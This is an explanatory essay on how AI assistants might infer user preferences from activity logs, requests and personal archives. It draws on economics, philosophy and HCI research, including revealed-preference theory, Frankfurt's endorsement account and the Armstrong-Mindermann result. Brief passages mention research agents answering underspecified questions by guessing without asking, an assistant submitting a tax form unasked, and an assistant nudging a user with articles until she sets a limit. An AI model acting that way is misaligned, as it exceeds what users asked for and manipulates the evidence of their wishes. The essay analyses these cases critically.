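# Inferring what users want from activity logs and from what they ask for

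## Activity logs, requests and endorsed wishes

People have mostly told computers what they want by pressing a button, typing a search or writing an instruction. With permission, AI assistants can now also read a person's activity log, a record of their behaviour that a device makes automatically. An assistant can use the log to guess at wishes the person never put into words, and can offer help or act before being asked. What people do and what they ask for are both evidence of what they want, but both can mislead. Researchers in human-computer interaction, economics and philosophy have each worked on parts of this problem.

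Suppose a person has opened the same tax form five times in two weeks without submitting it or asking her assistant for anything. Should the assistant act?

### What a log holds

The log of those two weeks might contain five openings, each with a time and a duration. It might also record the keys she pressed, the box she had reached when she closed the window, and the program she opened next. An assistant can count the repetitions and notice, for example, that every visit came after ten at night.

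The log doesn't show her reasons. She may be waiting for a statement from her employer, not understand one of the boxes, or dread the sum at the bottom. She may be copying figures into a mortgage application and not intend to submit the form at all. The log also omits alternatives she never saw, such as a shorter form that would have suited her, and anything she did away from the device. She may already have handed the whole task to her brother-in-law.

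*Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013), a chapter by researchers at Microsoft and Google, explains that activity logs capture what people did, including things they would forget or would rather not mention. Logs hold much less about why people did it or whether it satisfied them. Someone who leaves a page of search results without clicking may have found nothing useful, or may have read the answer on the results page itself. Averaging over millions of users tends to remove random noise but not this kind of ambiguity, and an assistant that watches one person doesn't have millions of users to average over.

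In one of the chapter's examples, logs from an office communication system showed that people were more likely to answer the phone when their status was "busy". The logs could not explain this, but a survey found that busy people assumed a call was important because the caller had chosen to phone when an email would have done. An assistant might reasonably have held back calls during "busy" periods, but that would have blocked the ones its user most wanted.

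Logs also record only what people do with the tools they have. Dumais and colleagues point out that you can't tell from search logs whether people would like to filter results by date if the page has no such filter. Similarly, the tax site's log will contain no questions if the site offers no way to ask them.

### Cameras, screenshots, events and accounts

Lifelogging is the continuous, automatic recording of a person's life for that person's own use. In *A Privacy by Design Approach to Lifelogging*, Gurrin, Albatal and colleagues define it more ambitiously as a permanent, unified record of everything a person experiences. Their definition covers storage, analysis and retrieval of the data as well as its capture. They note that the person may not know everything the record contains because the capture is passive.

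*Challenges and Opportunities of Lifelog Technologies*, by Jacquemard, Novitzky and colleagues, traces the idea of lifelogging to 1945, when the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the Memex, an imagined mechanical supplement to memory. Steve Mann began wearing a camera in the 1980s, and from 2001 to 2007 Gordon Bell digitised his books, music, memos and photographs for MyLifeBits, a Microsoft project. Microsoft also built the SenseCam, a camera designed for lifelogging. The US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called LifeLog but withdrew it within two years, after a controversy over privacy.

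Four kinds of log matter most for present assistants, and each would give a different picture of the tax form.

A wearable camera takes several pictures a minute, up to 4,000 a day according to Gurrin and colleagues, and it would record the unopened letters on the desk as well as the screen. Smart glasses are the current form of this camera, and they still miss whatever happens out of frame. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an assistant called Satori whose guidance could go wrong when the wearer did something outside the camera's view.

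Screenshots would show which box she stopped at. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, an experimental feature from earlier in 2026, captured the screen and periodically used a model to summarise recent activity as written memories. Its replacement, Computer History, instead logs interaction events, which 9to5Mac lists as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. It takes no screenshots and records no sound, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026). An event log would record the five openings in detail but might leave out what was on the page.

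Connected mail and calendar accounts are the remaining kind. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list Apple's iCloud as an October addition. A mailbox is partly an activity log and partly a personal archive, meaning the files, photos, messages and objects a person has kept, by choice or by neglect. One message from an accountant, confirming that the return was filed on Tuesday, would overturn what the five openings suggest. An assistant without access to the mailbox would have no sign that the message existed.

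### What a request holds

A request is what a person explicitly asks an assistant to do. If the woman with the tax form types "help me finish this", she makes it clear that she wants help finishing the form, which more logging might never have shown. But she will type it only if she thinks to ask and believes the assistant can help.

Drawing on cognitive psychology, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, a theoretical paper, that people who use language models face three uncertainties: what the task should be, how to instruct the model, and what to expect back. They also argue that people adapt their intentions to what they think a system can do. Someone who regards her assistant as a tool for drafting emails will not think to ask it about box 14, so her silence is weak evidence of whether she would welcome help. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026)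 start from the same problem in *Deep Personalization*. They built Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen, because users of ordinary assistants must first recognise when AI could help them.

When people do ask for something, they often leave out information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and compared the first and last versions of questions the three had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. The missing information was most often the scope of the question (45% of the 176), followed by the precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison (33%). The rate is high partly because the sample excluded questions that worked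 the first time. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) used a wider sample, a public set of chatbot conversations, and classified more than 23% of queries as severely underspecified, which is a more serious fault.

Assistants tend to fill such gaps by guessing. When Wen and colleagues removed details from complete questions and gave the shortened questions to three research agents, the answers met the original need less well, although the citations were about as sound as before. The agents often went ahead without asking, even when they recognised that something was missing. The user then gets a properly sourced answer to a slightly different question, and the difference is hard for them to notice.

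Longer requests only partly solve the problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often met unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and were more likely to fail them after a model update. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse, because the models of the time followed long, complicated instructions poorly.

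### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

A revealed preference is what a person's choices, taken at face value, suggest she prefers. A stated preference is what she says she prefers, in a request, a setting or a survey. An endorsed preference is what she would still want after informed reflection. Philosophers use similar terms for endorsed preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses "informed preferences" for those a person would have if rational and informed, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses "deep preferences" for those that would best satisfy her deeper values and commitments.

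In the tax form example, these can easily differ. She closed the window five times and did something else, so her revealed preference is to put the form off, though one could equally say that she keeps coming back to it and wants it done. In January she told the assistant to make sure she filed early, which is her stated preference. But suppose her income last year was too low for her to have to file. If she had known that, she would have wanted to forget about the form altogether.

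Data on revealed preferences already exist, and Gabriel grants that they could help an assistant react in real time. However, they are informative only about choices people actually face, and people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. People also lower their wants to fit poor circumstances. Many commercial systems treat engagement, such as clicks, time spent and replies, as a sign of value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing any value she holds. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry meant to learn a household's preferences by observing what it eats. Such a pantry could predict very accurately when the biscuits will run out without establishing whether anyone in the house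 wants more.

Following stated preferences allows for the possibility that a person wants help behaving differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes this policy as "do as I say, not as I do". The paper also warns that statements people make in hypothetical or artificial settings may be especially inaccurate.

Endorsed preferences seem the right target for an assistant meant to serve its user, but nobody can observe them directly. Gabriel notes that estimating them requires applying a corrective filter to observed preferences, and somebody has to choose that filter. An assistant that decides its user would "really" want to file tonight is interpreting her behaviour through its own view of good conduct. Even after reflection, a well-informed person can still want something bad for herself or for others.

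Making a request is behaviour, like the actions recorded in a log, and people sometimes ask in haste, so requests do not give direct access to endorsed wishes. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT complete her homework although she needs to learn the subject. Her request is clear, but fulfilling it works against that need.

People can also be wrong about what drives their own choices. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of invented email situations, 750 pairs in all, and asked in which one they would rather have AI draft the reply. Their choices were related to the effort of writing the email but not to its urgency, yet they ranked urgency first when asked afterwards which factors mattered. The paper calls this a complete inversion,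 which is too strong, because effort ranked a close second (an average rank of 2.18, against 2.06 for urgency). Always guessing the more common answer would have predicted 55.2% of choices correctly, compared with 57.7% for a rule built on the stated rankings and 61.3% for a rule built on behaviour. Self-reports were therefore a poor guide, and behaviour was only somewhat better. The participants were also describing their preferences in general, which is different from asking for help with a particular email.

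Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran a cleaner comparison, with money at stake. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The AI matched 74% of a person's later decisions when given their past choices and 71% when given their written instructions. Two past choices were enough for it to do as well as it did with the instructions. Most of the gap came from the difficulty of writing, since instructions that an AI composed for the same task did about as well as the choice data. Past choices worked better for about half the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and both worked equally well for the rest. When asked which version should act for them, participants picked the better one no more often than chance.

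Lotteries are a narrow domain, and both experiments used people's choices as the standard. Past choices have a natural advantage in predicting more choices of the same kind, and neither experiment shows which source comes closer to what a person would endorse on reflection.

### What to infer, what to keep, whether to act

An assistant with access to an activity log must decide what to observe, what to retain and when to step in, and it can get any one of these right while getting the others wrong. Shao and colleagues separate the three decisions in the design of Coco.

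To decide what to infer, a system builds a user model, which is the set of inferences it holds about one person. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) proposes a model made of plain sentences, each with a confidence, which the system revises as new observations arrive. For example, an entry might be "is stuck on the tax form", with a confidence of 0.5. A careful system would also include the alternative "is using the form for something else".

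Deciding what to keep is a separate matter because an inference can become outdated. "Is stuck on the tax form" stops being true once the user has filed, and if the system generalizes it to "is bad with money", that conclusion may affect its advice for years. Keeping records also makes resurfacing possible, which means showing a person an old record she did not look for. She might welcome last year's return next spring but might not welcome an old photo shown beside it.

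An assistant also has to decide whether to act proactively, which means suggesting or doing something that nobody asked for at that moment. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) splits this decision into whether to start an interaction and, if so, how to phrase it and how much initiative to take. Asking "do you want help with this form?" might briefly irritate the user. Submitting the form unasked could cost her money, so it is a different kind of step, however confident the assistant is that she wants the form finished.

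An offer of help when the user wanted none is a false alarm. A moment when she wanted help and the assistant stayed silent is a missed need. Researchers often summarise the two errors in an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision $P$, the share of offers that the user wanted, with recall $R$, the share of needs that the assistant met:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an assistant makes ten offers of help, six of them welcome, and the user needed help twelve times, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.55. F1 doesn't weight errors by the harm they do, so an unnecessary question and an unwanted tax submission would count the same.

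An assistant usually learns from its errors through implicit feedback, such as whether a user opens, ignores or dismisses a suggestion. This feedback is ambiguous, as the activity log is. A user who dismisses a suggestion may only be busy, and one who accepts it may gain nothing from it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* cautions designers against reading too much into either response. An assistant that offers nothing also never gets rejected, so a system trained only on reactions to its offers may learn to stop making them. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues have Coco search past activity for signs that it should have offered help, such as a user repeating the same operation. They acknowledge that these signs mark possible openings for help and do not confirm that the user wanted it. For example, five visits to a tax form could well count as a sign, even if the user is only copying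 figures into a mortgage application and needs no help.

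## Why the same behaviour can fit opposite wishes

Economists infer what people want from what they buy, using the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1938. They work backwards from the prices people faced and the things they bought to a utility function, a numerical ranking of options that would explain the purchases. If a shopper could afford either tea or coffee and took tea, tea ranks higher for her. The method doesn't require asking her anything, only that her choices be consistent with one another.

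Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that economists expect too much of this ranking. They expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually chooses (passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Consistent choices are no evidence that all of these coincide. Someone who bites her nails every day is consistent, but may still wish she didn't. Sen also attacks "definitional egoism", which counts whatever a person consistently chooses as self-interested. On that definition, a consistent person can never choose against her own interests.

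### When choices and interests come apart

One response is to keep using choices as evidence but learn when they mislead. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, call the preferences that represent a person's actual interests "normative preferences", and list five conditions under which these tend to differ from the preferences that choices reveal. Most of their evidence comes from saving and investment.

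The clearest condition is passive choice, where people accept a default that someone else picked. At four companies where employees had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies instead enrolled everyone who did not opt out, the figures were 86% to 96%. So many employees' interests are unlikely to have changed with the rule. A video service that automatically starts the next episode sets the same kind of default.

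Complexity, inexperience and marketing also distort choices. Participation in savings plans fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points for every ten funds added to the menu. New credit card holders paid five times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee made a person a third less likely to pay it again the following month. Marketing helps explain why some investors pay ten times as much as others for funds that track the same index.

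The remaining condition is that costs and benefits fall at different times. Beshears and colleagues imagine an effort that costs 4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and a person who halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. Well in advance, she values the effort at $-2+3=1$, so she would commit to it. When the time comes, she values it at $-4+3=-1$, so she puts it off. Her two choices reveal conflicting preferences, and an economist needs a further assumption to decide which represent her interests.

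A tax form meets at least three of these conditions. It is complicated, most people fill one in only once a year, and the unpleasant part comes first.

### Standing behind a wish

Knowing what it means for a person to endorse a wish would help us decide which of two conflicting choices represents her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an answer in a 1971 essay, which course notes from Pomona College summarize and quote. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. If the person also wants that first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug.

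Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants the craving not to move him. The willing addict takes it and is delighted with his condition. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has never considered whether he wants to want it. All three could behave the same way, so their activity logs could be identical. The wanton has no deeper wish about his craving, so an assistant that looks for such a wish behind a habit will sometimes be looking for something that doesn't exist.

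Other philosophers base endorsement on a person's judgement of what is worth doing (Gary Watson) or on her longer-term plans (Michael Bratman), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes. Accounts of this kind don't require the person to be well informed. For example, a woman who sincerely wants to be the sort of person who files on time passes Frankfurt's test even if, unknown to her, she has nothing to file. An endorsed preference is a more demanding standard because it does require the person to be well informed.

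### Twenty-two evenings of video

Suppose a log shows that a woman watched video late on 22 of the last 30 nights. Under interpretation A, an evening of video is worth 3 to her and the lost sleep is worth 2. Under interpretation B, video is worth only 1 and sleep is worth 2, but impulse adds 2 to the pull of video when she chooses.

People don't choose the better option every time, so models of this kind usually turn values into probabilities with the softmax rule, under which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its value. Under reading A, the chance that she watches is

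$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^2}\approx 0.73$$

Under reading B the impulse raises the pull of video from 1 to 3, and the sum is the same. Both readings predict about 22 evenings in 30. Since every possible sequence of evenings has the same probability under one reading as under the other, an observer who starts with even odds between them will still have even odds however many evenings they observe.

But the right way to help her is opposite in the two cases. An assistant that queues up the next episode gives her something worth 1 more than sleep if reading A is true, but leaves her worse off by 1 each time she watches if reading B is true.

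Now suppose that at noon one day she sets a limit that blocks video after eleven at night. Say that a person who fits reading A would do this with probability 0.1, and a person who fits reading B with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, even odds become

$$P(B\mid \text{limit})=\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.1}\approx 0.86$$

A single act at noon is better evidence than a month of evening activity, because the impulse is absent at noon. But the figure of 0.86 depends on the assumed probabilities. An observer who had given reading B only a 20% chance beforehand would now give it 60%. If many people set limits just to please a partner, so that the probability of setting one under reading A is 0.3, an observer who started at even odds would reach only 0.67. How sure an assistant should be before acting also depends on how bad each mistake would be. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz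 included this in a rule for when an assistant should act unasked.

In a third reading, C, video is worth 3 and sleep 2, as in reading A, but at noon guilt about her evenings adds 2 to the appeal of sleep. Sleep is then ahead by 4 to 3, the same margin as the 2 to 1 in reading B, so she is just as likely to set the limit as in B. By night the guilt has worn off, and she watches with probability 0.73. If the observer starts with all three readings equally likely, the limit leaves reading A with a probability of 0.08 and readings B and C with 0.46 each. The earlier answer of 0.86 was so confident because the observer had not considered reading C.

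### Separating goals from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a rival like reading C can always be constructed. The paper divides a person into two parts. Her reward function, $R$, scores actions by how much she wants them. Her planner, $p$, turns those wants into actions and includes all her habits, biases and mistakes. Her policy, $\pi$, is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and reward function fit the evidence if $p(R)=\pi$.

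Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any wish. More data cannot change this, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The bedtime limit is part of her policy. Her answers to questions are too, if the policy covers conversation, and believing them requires an assumption about her planner.

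The mistakes could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function would make its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have achieved) at least half the worst possible. Observing the person cannot rule out that reward function.

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them, and find that this makes matters no better. Running any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, since each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code:

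- The woman wants nothing at all, and watching video on 22 evenings is simply what she does.
- She wanted exactly what she did on each of the 30 evenings, including the eight without video.
- She wanted the opposite on every evening, and always chose what she wanted least.

A sensible account of her is probably longer than any of these, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of that effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, but they do not prove it. They also have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account was very short.

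A sensible account of a user's behaviour pairs a set of wants with a planner that pursues them. If every want is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever it receives, the two reversals cancel out and the predicted behaviour stays the same. Describing both reversals takes almost no code, so a preference for simple explanations cannot settle whether the user likes video or hates it.

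Yet people infer one another's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think wishes can still be inferred, but their result means that an assistant's designers have to get such assumptions from somewhere other than the log.

### Building in assumptions about error

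Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already written an algorithm along these lines in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. It uses the softmax rule and also allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward at delay $d$ by $1+kd$, where the constant $k$ measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, yet prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30.

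Some people foresee their own impatience and some don't. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two characters on a small map of streets and restaurants. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Beth, who has similar tastes, expects that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given a route, the researchers' algorithm infers which combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and foresight would make it likely. Beth's detour makes little sense for somebody who simply prefers doughnuts, but the algorithm doesn't rule out that it was taken by somebody who was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed.

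The bedtime limit is like Beth's detour. Hyperbolic discounting exaggerates rewards that are close at hand, so it can explain an impulse at eleven at night but not a burst of guilt at noon. An algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting will therefore choose reading B and rule out reading C. Her behaviour alone does not show which reading is correct, so the algorithm's accuracy depends on whether the assumption is true of this woman.

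Evans and colleagues' experiments don't settle that. In one of them, 50 people saw a character visit the doughnut shop twice and reach the café once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, whereas a version without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the participants, 54% thought the character preferred the café, but with only 50 people, that is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The comparison is also loose, because 0.59 is the probability a single observer assigns to a preference, while 54% is the share of people who chose one answer.

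Their other experiments turned out better. Among 120 people who knew that the character had accurate information and had already seen the character choose the café, the most popular explanation for Alice's route was giving in to temptation, and for Beth's it was avoiding temptation. When another 71 people wrote explanations in their own words, the three most common kinds were the three that the algorithm rated highest. But the characters were fictional and had no true preferences, so Evans and colleagues used people's guesses as the standard, and they name finding a better one as a priority. The experiments are good evidence that the algorithm makes roughly the same assumptions as people. If those assumptions are wrong about someone, both the algorithm and the human observers will be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a mistaken model of a person can lead to disastrous decisions made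 with high confidence.

More recent theory addresses a different kind of error, one that shrinks as the person gains experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what she wants. They model her either as "no-regret", which roughly means that her average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, or as settling gradually into softmax choice. For each case they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences, or prove that no guarantee is possible. Beshears and colleagues had already recommended a similar approach in practice, which was to give more weight to the choices of experienced people. Experience would help with a confusing tax form but much less with the video habit, since on reading B the woman already knows what she wants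 and the impulse returns every night.

### When more use means less welfare

An observer that also chooses what a person sees next can unintentionally strengthen that person's impulses. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest ate them all, but may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their mathematical model, the platform aims to make its users happy rather than to make a profit, but it can observe only how long they stay.

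The user in the model has two parts. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. A session unfolds as follows:

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app, correctly anticipating how sessions there tend to go.
2. Each item is worth $\bar v$ to system 2 on average, as long as its interest lasts. Each item also takes up time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere.
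3. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. The expected number of items it wants is therefore $1/(1-q)$.
4. Each item also has a probability $p$ of hooking system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ "moreishness".
5. Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of them costs $W$ and brings nothing.

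If the user opens the app at all, her expected welfare $S$ and the expected length of her session $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers welfare. If the expected welfare of a visit is negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero. With $\bar v=3$ and $W=1$, the formulas give these results:

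| Chance of still wanting more ($q$) | Moreishness ($p$) | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Two of the rows have sessions of five items. In one, the user leaves with a welfare of 10. In the other, she wanted only two of the items and would rather have skipped the rest. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish them. If it keeps making its content more moreish, use will climb steadily until the user suddenly quits. Her longest sessions come just before she quits, when she gains nothing from them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why the people who announce that they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users.

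Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose that $\bar v$ rises with moreishness, as $3+2p$, while $q$ stays at 0.5. Welfare then climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at $p=0.5$, and up to that point more use means a happier user. Welfare then falls, reaching zero at about $p=0.88$, where sessions average more than nine items.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when the content that maximises use differs from the content that maximises welfare, the first is either more moreish, or holds people's interest for longer while being worth less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough. Conversely, if no available content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, maximising use comes close to maximising welfare.

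An assistant that works only for its user has the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranks content according to a person's own activity would, without other information, also have to favour whatever she engages with most. So they look for additional evidence. A platform can ask people how satisfied they were after a session, and check whether longer sessions leave them happier. It can count how many people visit, since long sessions among a shrinking number of visitors suggest moreish content. It can also insert a break, after which people who are still interested will carry on and those who were only hooked will often leave. If more users choose to add breaks as the platform pursues longer sessions, that suggests the sessions are getting worse for them. The bedtime limit is similar evidence about one person.

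The model makes three strong assumptions: the user correctly predicts her own sessions, her tastes never change, and every item comes from the same pool. A user who underestimated how long she would stay would keep coming back even after her visits had become harmful, and the platform might never see the sudden departures that serve as its warning. The model shows that use and welfare can diverge, and experiments have measured how far they diverge by comparing what people use with what they judge worthwhile.

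### Is endorsement any more stable?

Reading B and the two-system model both favour the person who plans at noon over the person who watches at eleven, which could just be a prejudice towards planning. Watson objected in 1975 that if a desire needs the backing of a second-order desire, the second-order desire seems to need the backing of a third-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a "decisive commitment" stops the series, but Watson called this arbitrary.

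Peeters (2016) traces the rest of this exchange in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt replied in 1988 that stopping is not arbitrary when no conflict or doubt remains, just as a person who has checked a sum has no reason to go on checking it. In 1992 he described endorsement as "satisfaction", the absence of any inclination to change one's condition. An observer can look for signs of this. A woman who sets a bedtime limit and leaves it alone for months seems satisfied with it, while one who changes it every day does not. Peeters thinks satisfaction is too weak a test and conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of a person as active. In practice, someone who has merely given up hoping for better evenings would also pass the test.

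Peeters also reports a different objection from the philosopher David Velleman, that when people identify with some of their motives, they may be mistaking an ideal image of themselves for who they are. This lends some support to reading C. The woman may set her limit because she likes to think of herself as someone who goes to bed early, even though her evenings of video are among the best parts of her week.

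As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can abandon an earlier plan and still govern herself. If she lifts the limit at eleven to finish a film with her sister, she has not necessarily given in to anything. Endorsement can also come from outside influence, and brainwashing could make a person approve of almost any motive. Philosophers have tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions about how the approval arose, but they have struggled to state those conditions without assuming what they set out to explain. An assistant could easily influence a person in a milder way. If it shows her articles about sleep until she sets a limit, it has helped create the evidence it then relies on.

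Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and another study in which some participants reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. They conclude that an observer cannot simply accept what a person says about which of her choices are mistakes.

This is a good reason not to treat any single answer as final, but it doesn't favour relying on behaviour instead, which depends just as much on how the options are presented. In the savings plans, changing the default could more than double enrolment. Beshears and colleagues argue that self-reports deserve some weight, and that it would be strange to work out someone's interests without at least considering her own view of them. They recommend combining several imperfect sources, such as decisions people must make without a default, choices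 made after training, and people's reports of how confident they are.

Some of the apparent instability may also come from asking about two things at once. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that "endorsement" covers two distinct attitudes, both of which contribute to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that seems to call for such a distinction, in which a woman concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot recognise herself in doing it. Similarly, "should you go to bed earlier?" and "do you want your phone to stop you?" are different questions, and a person can honestly answer yes to one and no to the other. An assistant could ask both, at noon on one day and late in the evening on another. If the user's answers keep changing, she may have no settled wish, and the most the assistant can reasonably do is offer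 a limit that she can lift herself.

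## What people keep and return to in personal archives

Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied how people store, lose and search for their own files and photographs, and have found that people often don't keep the things they value or don't go back to them. This makes it harder for an assistant to infer what people want from a personal archive, because it has to assume some link between what they keep or revisit and what they value.

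### Gordon Bell's archive

Gordon Bell is the most thoroughly recorded person in this research, and Microsoft's MyLifeBits project used his life as its test material. Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006), in *MyLifeBits*, counted 245,371 items in his archive in November 2005. Emails, web pages and pictures made up 86% of the items, while video took up more than half of the 108 gigabytes. The only papers Bell still kept were stock certificates. The software saved every web page he visited, every instant message and every phone call, and logged all his mouse and keyboard activity.

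Bell had started by naming more than 30,000 items and sorting them into about 1,500 folders, which became overwhelming as the collection grew. The team replaced the folders with a database that stores about 20 common attributes for each item and links between items, so people can search by association. Someone who remembers only that she looked at a document on a trip to Boston can find that day in her location trail and look for the document among the items she had open. One real search that Gemmell and colleagues describe found the model of a tile from an old home renovation through the contractor's invoice.

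They say that having such a "surrogate memory" feels freeing and secure. When one of them lost four months of saved web pages in a disk failure, he took it as a severe emotional blow, and months later he was still searching for lost pages. They write that they never regretted recording something but often regretted not recording more. In a passage from his book Total Recall, quoted in Xconomy's *Microsoft's Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate*, Bell explains that he hoarded old papers because he knew he would someday need to find at least one of them again. Bell, Gemmell and Lueder predicted in *Realizing Memex… Digital Capture, Storage, and Utilization of All Personal Information* (2008) that the value of a person's records would grow faster than their quantity and exceed the cost of acquiring and keeping them.

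Bell's policy of keeping everything makes sense if storage is almost free, since even a tiny chance of needing an old invoice then justifies keeping it. But if someone follows this policy, we can't infer anything about how much she values a file from the fact that she kept it.

The project is limited as evidence that lifelogging helps people. Bell was an enthusiast studying a system he had helped design. The article lists successful searches but doesn't count failed ones, and nobody can tell which items he would have found anyway with ordinary folders and a good memory. To measure the benefit, someone would have to give similar people the same searches with and without the system.

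Recording also changed the researchers' behavior. They write that they routinely visited web pages just to make sure of having a copy, so a visit in their logs might not show any interest in reading the page. Gemmell and colleagues still suggest that the activity log can show how significant an item is by how much someone uses it. Their own experience with video counts against this. They had almost never watched their home videos until they built a screensaver that played random photos and clips. Watching it became a family activity, and the children joined in to comment on what came up. A ranking based on use would have put those videos near the bottom before then, even though they went unwatched only because there was no easy way to come across them.

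### Five uses for a record

In 2010, Bell's colleague Abigail Sellen, of Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, and Steve Whittaker, then at IBM, published a critique of lifelogging in Communications of the ACM, as Xconomy reported. They argued that its supporters had built recording technology without establishing what people would use the records for, and had confused records with memories. For example, a photograph of a lunch can help someone remember it, but she can also infer from the photograph that she was there without remembering it.

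Sellen and Whittaker distinguish five uses of personal archives. "Recollecting" means thinking back through an experience, perhaps to work out where you left your keys. "Reminiscing" means doing so for pleasure or sentiment. "Retrieving" means finding a particular document or fact, and "reflecting" means looking for patterns in your past. "Remembering intentions" means remembering things you still have to do, such as taking a medicine or going to an appointment.

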